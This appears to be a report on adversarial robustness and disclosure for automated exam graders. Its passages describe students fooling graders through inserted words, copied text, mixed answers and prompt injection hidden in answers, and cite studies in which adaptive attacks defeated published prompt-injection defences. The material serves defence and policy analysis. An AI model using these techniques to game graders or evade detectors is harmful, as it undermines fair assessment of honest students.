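The usual way to remove a weakness is adversarial training, which adds adversarial answers to the training data with the marks they deserve. For the seed question, a developer would take wrong answers such as the child's sentence about standing up, add the adverb to each, label them all "incorrect" and retrain the grader on the old and new answers together. The developer would then attack the new grader, add any answers that fooled it to the training data, and repeat.

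Suppose the adverb appears in 40 correct answers and 10 incorrect ones. A grader that treats it as a sign of a correct answer will be right on 80% of these answers, so training strengthens the connection. If the developer adds 30 wrong answers that contain the adverb, it appears in 40 correct and 40 incorrect answers and no longer helps to predict the mark. If the developer adds 300, the adverb becomes a sign of a wrong answer, and honest students who use it lose marks. Filighera and colleagues call adversarial training one of the most promising defences, but they warn that it typically makes a model less accurate on ordinary answers and often fails against new kinds of attack.

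Unlike students, developers have the grader's weights, so they can use gradients to find the changes that fool it before anyone else finds them. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares training on gradient-guided word swaps, inserted text and paraphrases, separately and in combination.

The most relevant test for exams comes from medicine. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied ACTA, a grader from the National Board of Medical Examiners, an American testing organisation. ACTA gives each new answer the same verdict as the most similar answer that people have already marked. The study used 36,735 real answers to 71 questions from an end-of-semester exam. Each question described a patient and asked, for example, for the most likely diagnosis.

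They then generated answers that imitated three things a student might do when unsure:

- copy words from the description of the patient;
- summarise the description (ChatGPT wrote the summaries);
- give the right answer along with plausible wrong ones, which the exam's rules count as incorrect.

In one experiment, they trained ACTA on 70% of the gamed answers from all three strategies and tested it on the rest. In another, they trained it on two strategies and tested it on the third, to see whether the training helped against a trick the developers had not foreseen. The table shows the share of gamed answers that ACTA accepted.

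| Strategy | Before training | Trained on all three | Trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied words | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Summary | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Right and wrong answers mixed | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% |

ACTA remained about as accurate on real answers after the training as before. To pass a 100-question exam with a pass mark of 50, a student would have needed to answer 12 questions correctly before the training and 48 after it, if they could write mixed answers to all the rest. Even if the developers had not foreseen the strategy, the student would still have needed 47 after the training.

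The last column matters most for openness, because students who know which tricks the developers trained on will look for another. Two of the three results are encouraging, but ACTA accepted copied words slightly more often than it had before any training, so training on the other two tricks gave no protection against this one. Combining ACTA with four models that specialise in medical or scientific language lowered the figure to 4.0%. The researchers point out that a program wrote these answers and that real students may behave differently.

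GPT-4, with no special training, accepted 1 of 100 mixed answers and 3 of 100 summaries, but 11 of 100 answers made of copied words. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) likewise found that language models comparing answers with a reference were hard to fool with a list of possible answers. Such graders may now largely resist one of the oldest tricks in short-answer exams, but they can still follow instructions hidden in an answer.

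### What explanations revealed about essay graders

To use adversarial training, a developer must know the grader's flaws, and explanations can help find them. In *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) used explanations to study three neural graders of American high-school essays, one based on BERT. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a blank essay, moves towards the real one in small steps and sums the gradients along the way. This gives each word a share of the score, and the shares add up to the whole.

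The words' shares hardly changed when the researchers shuffled an essay's sentences. The scores changed by 10%, 2% and 3% for the three graders, and almost half of the scores that changed went up. The BERT grader still agreed with human markers nearly as well without the quarter of the words that had the smallest shares. Singla and colleagues concluded that the graders treated an essay as a bag of words, where the score depends on which words appear and hardly at all on how they fit together. They call such graders overstable, because large changes to an essay barely affect its score.

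The same graders were also oversensitive. Adding three words to a 350-word essay could move the score by half the scale. The explanations showed why, since the added words received about three times as large a share of the score as words in a normal essay. Some of these words were rare in the training essays and had appeared mostly in essays with one particular score.

Singla and colleagues used this pattern to build a detector, a small network trained to classify whether somebody had added such words to an essay, based on its list of word shares. On added words that were not in the training data, it was right 94.3% of the time on average. A similar network given the BERT grader's internal representation of the essay instead of the word shares was right 71% of the time on one essay question, against 90% for the detector, and 60% against 99% on another. This is good evidence that explanations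 help defenders as well as attackers.

A defender can use explanations without showing them to students, so this result alone does not support disclosure. But in two of the three cases, Singla and colleagues were studying other researchers' published designs, and they found faults that high agreement with human markers had hidden.

A grader's written reasons can also help defend it, even when they don't reliably explain how it works. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues read GPT-4's reasons for its mistakes and found that it sometimes accepted a summary because it contained words associated with the right diagnosis. In their June 2026 study of prompt injection, Li and colleagues noticed that the reasons for an inflated score often mentioned the instruction in the student's answer, so they had a second program search the reasons for such mentions.

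### Sending doubtful answers to people

Texas refers answers to human scorers on a very large scale. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that an automated engine scored 9.69 million answers in the state's reading and language tests, and people then rescored about 28% of them. The state chose roughly a tenth at random. The others had unusual features or low-confidence scores from the engine. Whenever a person scored an answer, that score replaced the engine's.

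The engine scored answers less accurately when its confidence was low. On short answers, it gave the same score as a person about 15 percentage points less often in the low-confidence group than in the random sample. Two people also agreed with each other about 6 points less often, which suggests that some of these answers are hard to mark.

Referral is cheaper than having people mark everything. The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* reports that human scoring of the redesigned test would have cost up to $20 million more a year. With the engine, Texas hired almost 10,000 fewer scorers in 2024 than the year before and saved about $9.8 million.

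Before a board relies on a grader's confidence scores, it has to make them reflect how often the grades are correct. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) found that language models trained for grading gave confidence scores near 0.99 even to wrong grades. The paper corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores for the possible grades by a number *T* before converting them into probabilities. If there are two possible grades and their raw scores differ by 4, the model's confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.98. With *T* = 2, the difference shrinks to 2 and the confidence falls to 0.88. The developer picks the *T* that brings confidence closest to the share of correct grades on answers that people have marked.

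Their system then accepted only grades above a confidence threshold. Depending on the dataset, it could grade between 35% and 65% of answers at what the researchers call expert level. Teachers graded the rest, and the system used their corrections for further training. A board with 100,000 answers would still need people to mark at least 35,000.

Other models did worse in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven open models on science answers. Asking a model to state its confidence worked better than two more technical methods, although the study of undergraduate marking had found stated confidence useless. Even the best-calibrated model gave a randomly chosen correct verdict higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about two thirds of the time. If a school wanted at most 10% errors among the verdicts it accepted automatically,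 it could accept the larger models' verdicts on 31% of the schoolchildren's science answers on average, and on only 4% of long chemistry answers.

High confidence doesn't guarantee a correct mark in important exams either. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026), which includes exams for selecting an olympiad team, found that some high-confidence AI marks differed from the official ones. It recommends using confidence to decide what examiners review first, and having them review marks before they become final.

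How well referral catches deliberate cheating depends on what the student knows. It would have caught many of Filighera and colleagues' altered answers, but a student with the grader's weights could keep changing an answer until the grader's confidence passed the threshold. Random checks do not have this weakness, because nothing a student writes affects which answers the board picks.

AI can also check marking done by a person, an arrangement Williamson describes in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual. Fooling the AI then helps a student only if the person has also given too high a mark. Ofqual (2026) considers AI promising for this kind of quality assurance but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking".

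### Honest students under suspicion

Suppose 10,000 students sit an exam honestly and the board runs a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The detector will flag about 100 of them. If the exam has ten written answers and the detector checks each one separately with the same error rate, the chance that an honest student gets at least one flag is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. The board would then wrongly suspect about 956 students.

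A false-alarm rate of 1% is realistic for a good detector. Singla and colleagues built one that measures how predictable an essay's language is, and set it to flag 1% of ordinary essays. It caught nearly all shuffled essays and all of the nonsense essays from Perelman's BABEL generator. Their detector of added words was much less precise on one essay question. In a test where half of the essays were altered, it caught 99% of the altered ones, but 16% of its alarms were false, which means it flagged about 57 of 300 ordinary essays, or 19%.

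False alarms affect some groups of students more than others. Imagine that 1,000 of the 10,000 students are writing in a second language and that the detector wrongly flags 4% of them, or 40 students. If the overall rate is still 1%, the other 60 false alarms are spread over the remaining 9,000 students, so a second-language writer is six times as likely to be wrongly flagged. A board that published only the overall rate would hide this difference.

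Students with weak language skills are most obviously at risk, since unusual grammar can look like manipulation. Singla and colleagues asked 20 test takers and three experts to try to fool the graders of a major language testing company. Their detectors caught most of the nonsense, repetition and added words, but did badly with poor grammar and with answers that repeated part of the question. Poor grammar may just mean that someone is still learning the language, and repeating part of the question is a normal way to begin an answer.

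The markers in Filighera and colleagues' study had a similar bias, and one said it was hard to tell bad English from unnatural answers. They were more suspicious of honest answers that were less correct or less naturally worded. The correlation with correctness (−0.51) was at least as strong as the correlation with naturalness (−0.41), so low-performing students are at risk of suspicion even if their English is good.

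An "unusual" flag may mean little, as figures from Texas show. The engine flagged essays when its score seemed too high for a very short text or when its two internal models disagreed widely. Expert markers gave a zero for ideas to only 8% of the flagged essays in third grade and 48% in sixth grade, so most earned marks in both grades.

Those students at least had a person read their work. The engine automatically gave some other answers a zero, including essays of eight words or fewer and essays that mostly copied the passage or the question. About 15% of third-graders' essays got a zero for one of these two reasons. Such essays probably deserved few marks, but no human marker checked them for exceptions.

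Since a flag does not prove cheating, the fairest response is to have a person mark the answer again from the beginning. An innocent student then loses only time, and an answer that gained marks through a trick drops to the mark it deserves.

### Attackers who know the defence

Pearson has watched students adapt to a detector in a real exam. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes test takers who memorise an essay with gaps and fill them with words from the question. Websites and influencers sell or share these templates. Pearson's detector compares each essay with a list of known templates and measures how much of the text is the student's own.

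In a test on 106 essays, the detector caught 32 of the 55 that relied heavily on templates and flagged none of the other 51. With only 51 essays to test for false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 6%. People find the task difficult too. Two people who judged whether each of 4,000 essays used a template agreed on 77% of them, and markers often assume templated writing is original until they have seen the same phrases several times.

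After Pearson introduced the detector, the share of essays it caught steadily fell as advice on social media changed and students moved to new templates. Detection rose when Pearson updated its list, then fell again until the next update. Students only needed to know that the old templates had stopped earning high scores, not how the detector worked.

In one welcome change, online advice increasingly told test takers that a template alone would not be enough, and that they had to answer the question, fill the template's gaps with more than single words and avoid mistakes. Some of the effort that had gone into gaming the grader now went into writing better English.

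Pearson's experience illustrates why developers should test a defence against someone who knows how it works. Otherwise, a good result may mean only that nobody has yet tried to get around it. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) cites a strict version of this rule, which holds that testing a defence only against attacks that predate it proves nothing. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) applies Kerckhoffs's principle, which assumes the attacker knows how the defence works, so that a defence can't pass the test merely because the attacker doesn't understand it.

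*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports two studies in which attackers adapted to the defence. In one, they got past all eight published protections against prompt injection more than half of the time. In the other, they got past twelve protections more than 90% of the time. A defence in *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) held up better, stopping 94% of standard attacks and 87% of those designed to defeat it.

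The experiments on graders have not met this standard. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues tested ACTA on strategies they had chosen before they trained it. Singla and colleagues tested their detector on new words, but not on words an attacker had chosen to keep each word's share of the score low. An attacker who knew how the detector worked might spread the same effect over twenty words instead of three.

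A proper test would cover the whole marking system, including the detector, the confidence threshold and the human checks. Testers would get the grader's weights, all the rules, enough time to use them, and a reward for success. They would prepare their tricks and apply them to new questions, and human markers would decide what each answer deserved. The main result would be how often the final mark is too high, because fooling the grader doesn't help a student if a person corrects the mark.

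### How much resistance would justify opening a grader

An exam board could set a standard by working out how much an attack would help a student. On the 100-question exam with a pass mark of 50, a trick that gets 5% of wrong answers accepted lets a student pass with 48 right answers. If the trick works on only 1%, the student still needs 50 right answers. For exams that decide a licence or a university place, a board could reasonably require that informed testers get no more than 1% of wrong answers accepted after all checks. For essays, it could require that the best attack raises marks by less than the usual difference between two human markers.

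The board would need to test enough answers to support the claim. If the testers' best trick fails on 300 randomly chosen wrong answers in a row, the board can be 95% confident that it works on less than 1% of such answers. With 60 answers, the board could only be that confident that the trick works on less than 5%. These figures apply only to the tricks the testers found, so the testers' skill matters more than the number of answers. The board would also have to show that the defences do not lower honest students' marks, and check this separately for weak writers and second-language students.

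Current graders are not hard enough to fool. ACTA accepted 6.7% of mixed answers when the strategy was new to it and still accepted 4.1% after training on it, even though no informed attacker was involved. In the June 2026 study, even the better guard model let some attacks through, although the attackers knew nothing about the grader. Newer models may do better, but a board would have to show this with its own test.

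Opening a grader is much less risky where people determine every final mark, or where the grader is only for practice and the exam uses one with different weaknesses. Passing the test would not be quite enough for a grader that decides important results alone, because someone may find a new trick the following year and the board cannot take back weights it has published. The board would need a replacement ready, and human markers to take over until it had tested the replacement against the new trick.

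## What the law requires a grading body to disclose

The law may require an exam board to disclose the reasons for a particular grade, the logic by which the grader turns answers into grades, or the model itself. As of December 2026, no law in the European Union, England or the United States seems to give students a general right to the model. EU law has the strongest requirement to explain the logic, while England relies mainly on having a person re-mark the work. In the United States, what must be disclosed depends largely on whether a public body or a private company runs the test.

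### Exam answers as personal data

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), under the law that preceded the GDPR, that personal data includes exam scripts.

In 2009, Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed the same exam for the fourth time. After challenging the result unsuccessfully, he asked the accountants' institute for all the data it held about him. It sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script, and the Irish data protection commissioner told him that scripts were not generally personal data. The Court ruled that a candidate's script is personal data because the answers reflect what the candidate knows and how they think, the institute collects them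 to judge the candidate's abilities, and the result can decide whether the candidate enters a profession. It also ruled that the examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data. EU Law Analysis (2017) points out that those comments can also be the examiner's personal data.

The ruling therefore gives candidates access to reasons that somebody has recorded. The Court's definition of personal data includes opinions and assessments, so it very probably covers an automated mark and any written reason the board stores with it, and it may also cover the grader's confidence. But the right of access applies only to data that exist, so a board that has never calculated word-importance scores doesn't have to produce them.

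Candidates can't use this right to obtain the exam questions, because the questions aren't information about them. They also can't use their right to correct inaccurate data to improve their answers after the exam, but they can use it if the board has mixed up two scripts or if a comment doesn't accurately record the examiner's evaluation. The Court's second example may become important for automated grading, because a candidate could argue that a language model's written reason is inaccurate data if it had little to do with the mark. No court appears to have considered this argument.

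### The logic of an automated decision

The GDPR gives people stronger rights when a machine alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 allows such decisions only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly agreed. If the decision rests on a contract or on consent, the person can contest the result, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. In all these cases, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

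The CJEU explained what this phrase means in a case where an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet had to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer could understand which data it had used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because the customer could not be expected to understand it. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* adds that abstract explanations and general principles are not enough either.

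The words "actually applied" suggest that an explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it describes what determined the grade. A language model's plausible account would not then be enough if it left this out, and neither would a general description of the rubric if the grader relied on length.

The Court also suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. A credit applicant might learn the effect of a higher income, and a student might learn the effect of a single adverb. A board whose grader is weak enough to reward such a small change would have good reason to choose another form of explanation. It may be free to choose another, because the Court presented counterfactuals as one suitable option.

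Austrian law had generally denied people access to such information if it would reveal a trade secret. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not permit this blanket exclusion. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A board therefore can't refuse disclosure just by calling its grader a trade secret, but the authority could examine the grader's weights without showing them to the candidate.

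A board might also refuse access to protect test security, but the GDPR has no specific exemption for this. Article 23 lets the EU or a member state restrict access by law to protect important public interests or other people's rights, provided that the restriction is necessary and proportionate. A board relying on this article would have to point to such a law, not just its own security policy. It could also argue that releasing a copy of the data would harm other candidates, whose rights Article 15 protects. That argument seems stronger for a question the board plans to reuse than for a grading reason that applies to one answer.

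A board might still have these duties even if a person approves each machine mark. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen* concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculated credit scores but left the lending decision to lenders. In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an automated language-test score might count as a decision if a university relies heavily on it for admission. A teacher's approval probably wouldn't change the legal status of machine marks if the teacher hadn't read the answers. The Court has not yet applied this rule to exams.

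### Explanation and resistance to attack in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals more directly with automated graders. Annex III lists systems for evaluating learning outcomes as high-risk in schools, universities and vocational training. Article 6 exempts some systems that do minor or preparatory work, which might include a program that only checks marks a person has already given. But the exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and a lawyer could argue that grading a student is profiling.

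Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. For example, a student can use it if a school or board uses a high-risk system's output to make a significant decision that the student believes harms their fundamental rights. The right applies even if a person made the final decision, so it covers some cases that fall outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. It entitles the student to reasons and some of the logic, but not to the model itself.

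Article 15 of the same Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. They must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". That phrase describes an adversarial answer almost exactly, but students are authorised to submit answers, so it isn't clear that a student who adds an adverb is an unauthorised third party.

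Together, the two articles weaken a board's case for refusing to explain a grade on the grounds that the explanation would help students fool the grader. The candidate can reply that if one honest explanation is enough to fool the grader, the grader may not be resistant enough for high-stakes use. That reply wouldn't settle the matter, since the Act requires an appropriate level of resistance rather than a perfect one.

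The Act also requires disclosure to the board and to regulators, who are better placed than students to assess the system. Under Article 13, developers have to give the board instructions that cover the grader's accuracy and foreseeable risks. Under Article 74, regulators can obtain its documentation and training data. They can also obtain its source code if they need it to check compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. These duties are the closest the Act comes to requiring disclosure of the model itself, and neither article entitles students to the information.

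None of the EU AI Act's obligations for high-risk graders applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new start date as 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists education among the fields affected and describes a grace period for systems already on the market. Under the Act's 2024 wording, these systems must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

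Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so students probably can't rely on it before December 2027 either. Someone might argue that it already applies, because it is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed obligations. Until a court decides, a student who wants an explanation has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

### England's requirement for a human marker

Ofqual regulates about 240 awarding organisations in England, which issue about 11 million certificates a year. In September 2023, it told them that they may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. Ofqual (2024) explains that its rules require human judgement in marking, and that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make the results unfair. Ofqual updated this policy on 16 July 2026. BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* quotes Ofqual as saying that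 the "regulatory approach remains the same".

The rule also protects students who complain. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes Ofqual's definition of an assessor as a person who marks work or reviews marking. A board therefore can't respond to a complaint by having a second model mark the answer again.

Some computer marking is still allowed. Ofqual doesn't count a system as AI if human experts set all its marking rules and it can't adapt beyond them. A program that gives a mark for the word "oxygen" would meet this exception, and a keyword grader like Edgenuity's might too. The ban on AI wouldn't apply to such a system, but Ofqual would still require its marks to follow the assessment criteria.

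Ofqual has not settled how much human involvement is enough when an exam board combines AI with human marking. Williamson cites a legal argument that the AI is the real decision-maker if a person automatically carries out its decisions, for instance because an employer has told them to. On that view, having a person sign every script would not satisfy a requirement for human judgement.

When schools request a review of a GCSE or A-level mark, they can also ask for the reviewer's reasons, which are based on the mark scheme. The reviewer can change the mark only if they find an error, such as a mark that nobody could reasonably have given under that scheme, and not just because they would have given a different mark. A school that is still dissatisfied can appeal to the exam board. Ofqual (2026) sets out these arrangements in its yearly guide for schools and colleges.

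The procedure might be harder to run for marks given by AI. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) calls the right to challenge a mark and have it reviewed a basic principle, and says much more work is needed on what it would mean for AI marking. According to Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026), Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs in January 2026 that students should be able to ask why they received a mark. He thought appeals would be difficult if AI had been the primary marker.

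British data protection law differs from the EU's on exam scripts. The Data Protection Act 2018 exempts what candidates write in an exam from the right of access, but not the examiner's comments. If a candidate asks for marks or comments before the results are published, the board can delay its reply until 40 days after publication or five months after the request, whichever comes first. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives organisations more freedom to make significant decisions by machine alone, but they must still give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

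Universities mark their own degrees outside Ofqual's rules. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) explains that the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which handles students' complaints, can't consider matters of academic judgement, which the OIA defines as those where an academic expert's opinion is essential. A student therefore can't normally ask it to decide that an essay deserved a better mark.

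But the OIA can examine who or what decided the mark, because that is a question of fact. In one case it published in 2025, a business student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied it, and the OIA found it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account than to an AI detector. Wonkhe suggests that the university's defence would be weaker if it had officially let AI produce the first mark. A full second marking by an academic would restore the defence but remove most of the saving from using AI.

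### Secret scores in American courts

In the most relevant American case, the Houston school district rated teachers with software from the company SAS, which estimated how much each teacher had improved students' test results. The district used the scores in dismissal decisions. SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets, so teachers couldn't check their own scores, and the district didn't check them either. An expert for the teachers got limited access during the lawsuit but still couldn't reproduce the scores.

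In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. Under the Fourteenth Amendment, a state can't deprive people of property without due process, and a protected job counts as property. The judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to verify their scores, but he did not order SAS to publish its algorithms. In his view, if a public body's use of a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to end the policy without disclosing the trade secret.

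The district settled later that year, so the case never reached a final judgment. Its reasoning could still help students, because an American diploma can also count as property. In *Debra P. v. Turlington* (1981), a federal appeals court held that Florida could not withhold diplomas based on a test unless the test covered what schools had taught. But courts usually defer to schools on academic questions. The constitutional rule also doesn't normally bind private testing companies, so their test takers have to rely mainly on contracts and legislation.

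The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) covers schools and education agencies that receive federal education funding. They must let parents, or students once they turn 18 or enter college, inspect the student's education records within 45 days of a request. They must also respond to reasonable requests to explain the records. An explanation can include the reasons for a grade, but nothing in the Act clearly requires schools to disclose a grader's logic. Students can use FERPA to correct a wrongly recorded grade, but not to argue that a correctly recorded one was too low. Question booklets that don't identify the student generally aren't education records.

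No state seems to require a testing agency to publish its scoring model. In Texas, where an engine scores most written answers on state tests, families could ask in 2024 to have an answer rescored for a $50 fee, which the state waived if the score rose. A 1979 New York law lets people who take admission tests obtain many of the questions, along with their own answers and the correct ones. The law limits how far testing agencies can use test security as a reason for secrecy, but the legislature wrote it for tests with an answer key, long before neural graders existed.

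A newer California rule comes closer to the GDPR. From 1 January 2027, businesses that replace human decision-makers with automated technology for certain important decisions, including those about educational credentials, will have to explain the technology's logic to affected people who ask. They can withhold trade secrets. The rule applies to businesses, so it may not help students at public schools or people taking tests run by non-profit organisations.

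### A failed candidate and a board that pleads test security

Suppose the seed question appears in a school-leaving exam. A candidate writes "Because the seed needs liquid", and a neural grader rejects the answer because the word "plant" is missing. The lost mark makes the candidate fail. The candidate asks for reasons, and the board refuses because it plans to reuse the question and fears that an explanation would show other students how to fool the grader.

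The board's file contains the answer, the mark, the grader's confidence (0.48) and a language model's explanation that the answer "is unclear about the root". The table shows what a candidate could probably obtain in each place if a public exam board held the file.

| Item | EU | England | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate's answer | yes | usually, through the school | yes, if it is an education record |
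| The stored reason | yes | yes | yes, if it is an education record |
| The confidence figure | probably | probably | uncertain |
| The exam question | not under the GDPR | for GCSEs and A levels, after the exam | depends on the test and state |
| The logic of the grader | yes, subject to trade secrets | some information about the decision | no general right |
| The weights | no | no | no |
| A new mark from a person | usually, if a machine decided alone | yes | depends on the state |

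In the EU, if the machine made the decision alone, giving the candidate the stored reason would not be enough. The candidate could ask for the procedure the grader actually applied, and an honest reply would have to mention the missing word. If the board claimed that this was a trade secret, it would have to show the information to the data protection authority or a court. No authority or court has yet had to decide, in a reported case, whether the risk of gaming justifies hiding a grader's mistake from the student it harmed.

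The candidate would have a strong argument, because hiding the mistake would make the grade much harder to contest, and the CJEU has said the purpose of an explanation is to let people contest automated decisions. The board could reply that having a person re-mark the work would correct this grade without revealing the flaw to everyone else. An authority might well accept this as a practical solution, but the GDPR treats human intervention and information about the logic as separate rights, so offering a re-mark doesn't clearly excuse the board from explaining the grader's logic.

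In England, the board would have broken Ofqual's rules before the candidate asked for anything, because no person had marked the answer. A human reviewer should see that "liquid" covers the point about water and award the mark. The board's plan to reuse the question would not justify refusing the review, since the reviewer would work for the board and could keep the question confidential. The candidate might still never find out that the grader had checked for the word "plant".

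In the United States, FERPA would let the candidate read the stored reason and ask what it meant, but the board could probably keep the question and the model confidential. If the state offered no human re-mark, the candidate would have to argue that the state had withheld a diploma without due process. Under the reasoning in the Houston case, the state could keep the grader's workings secret but could not use it to fail students who had no way to check its marks. No court appears to have applied that reasoning to a machine-graded exam.
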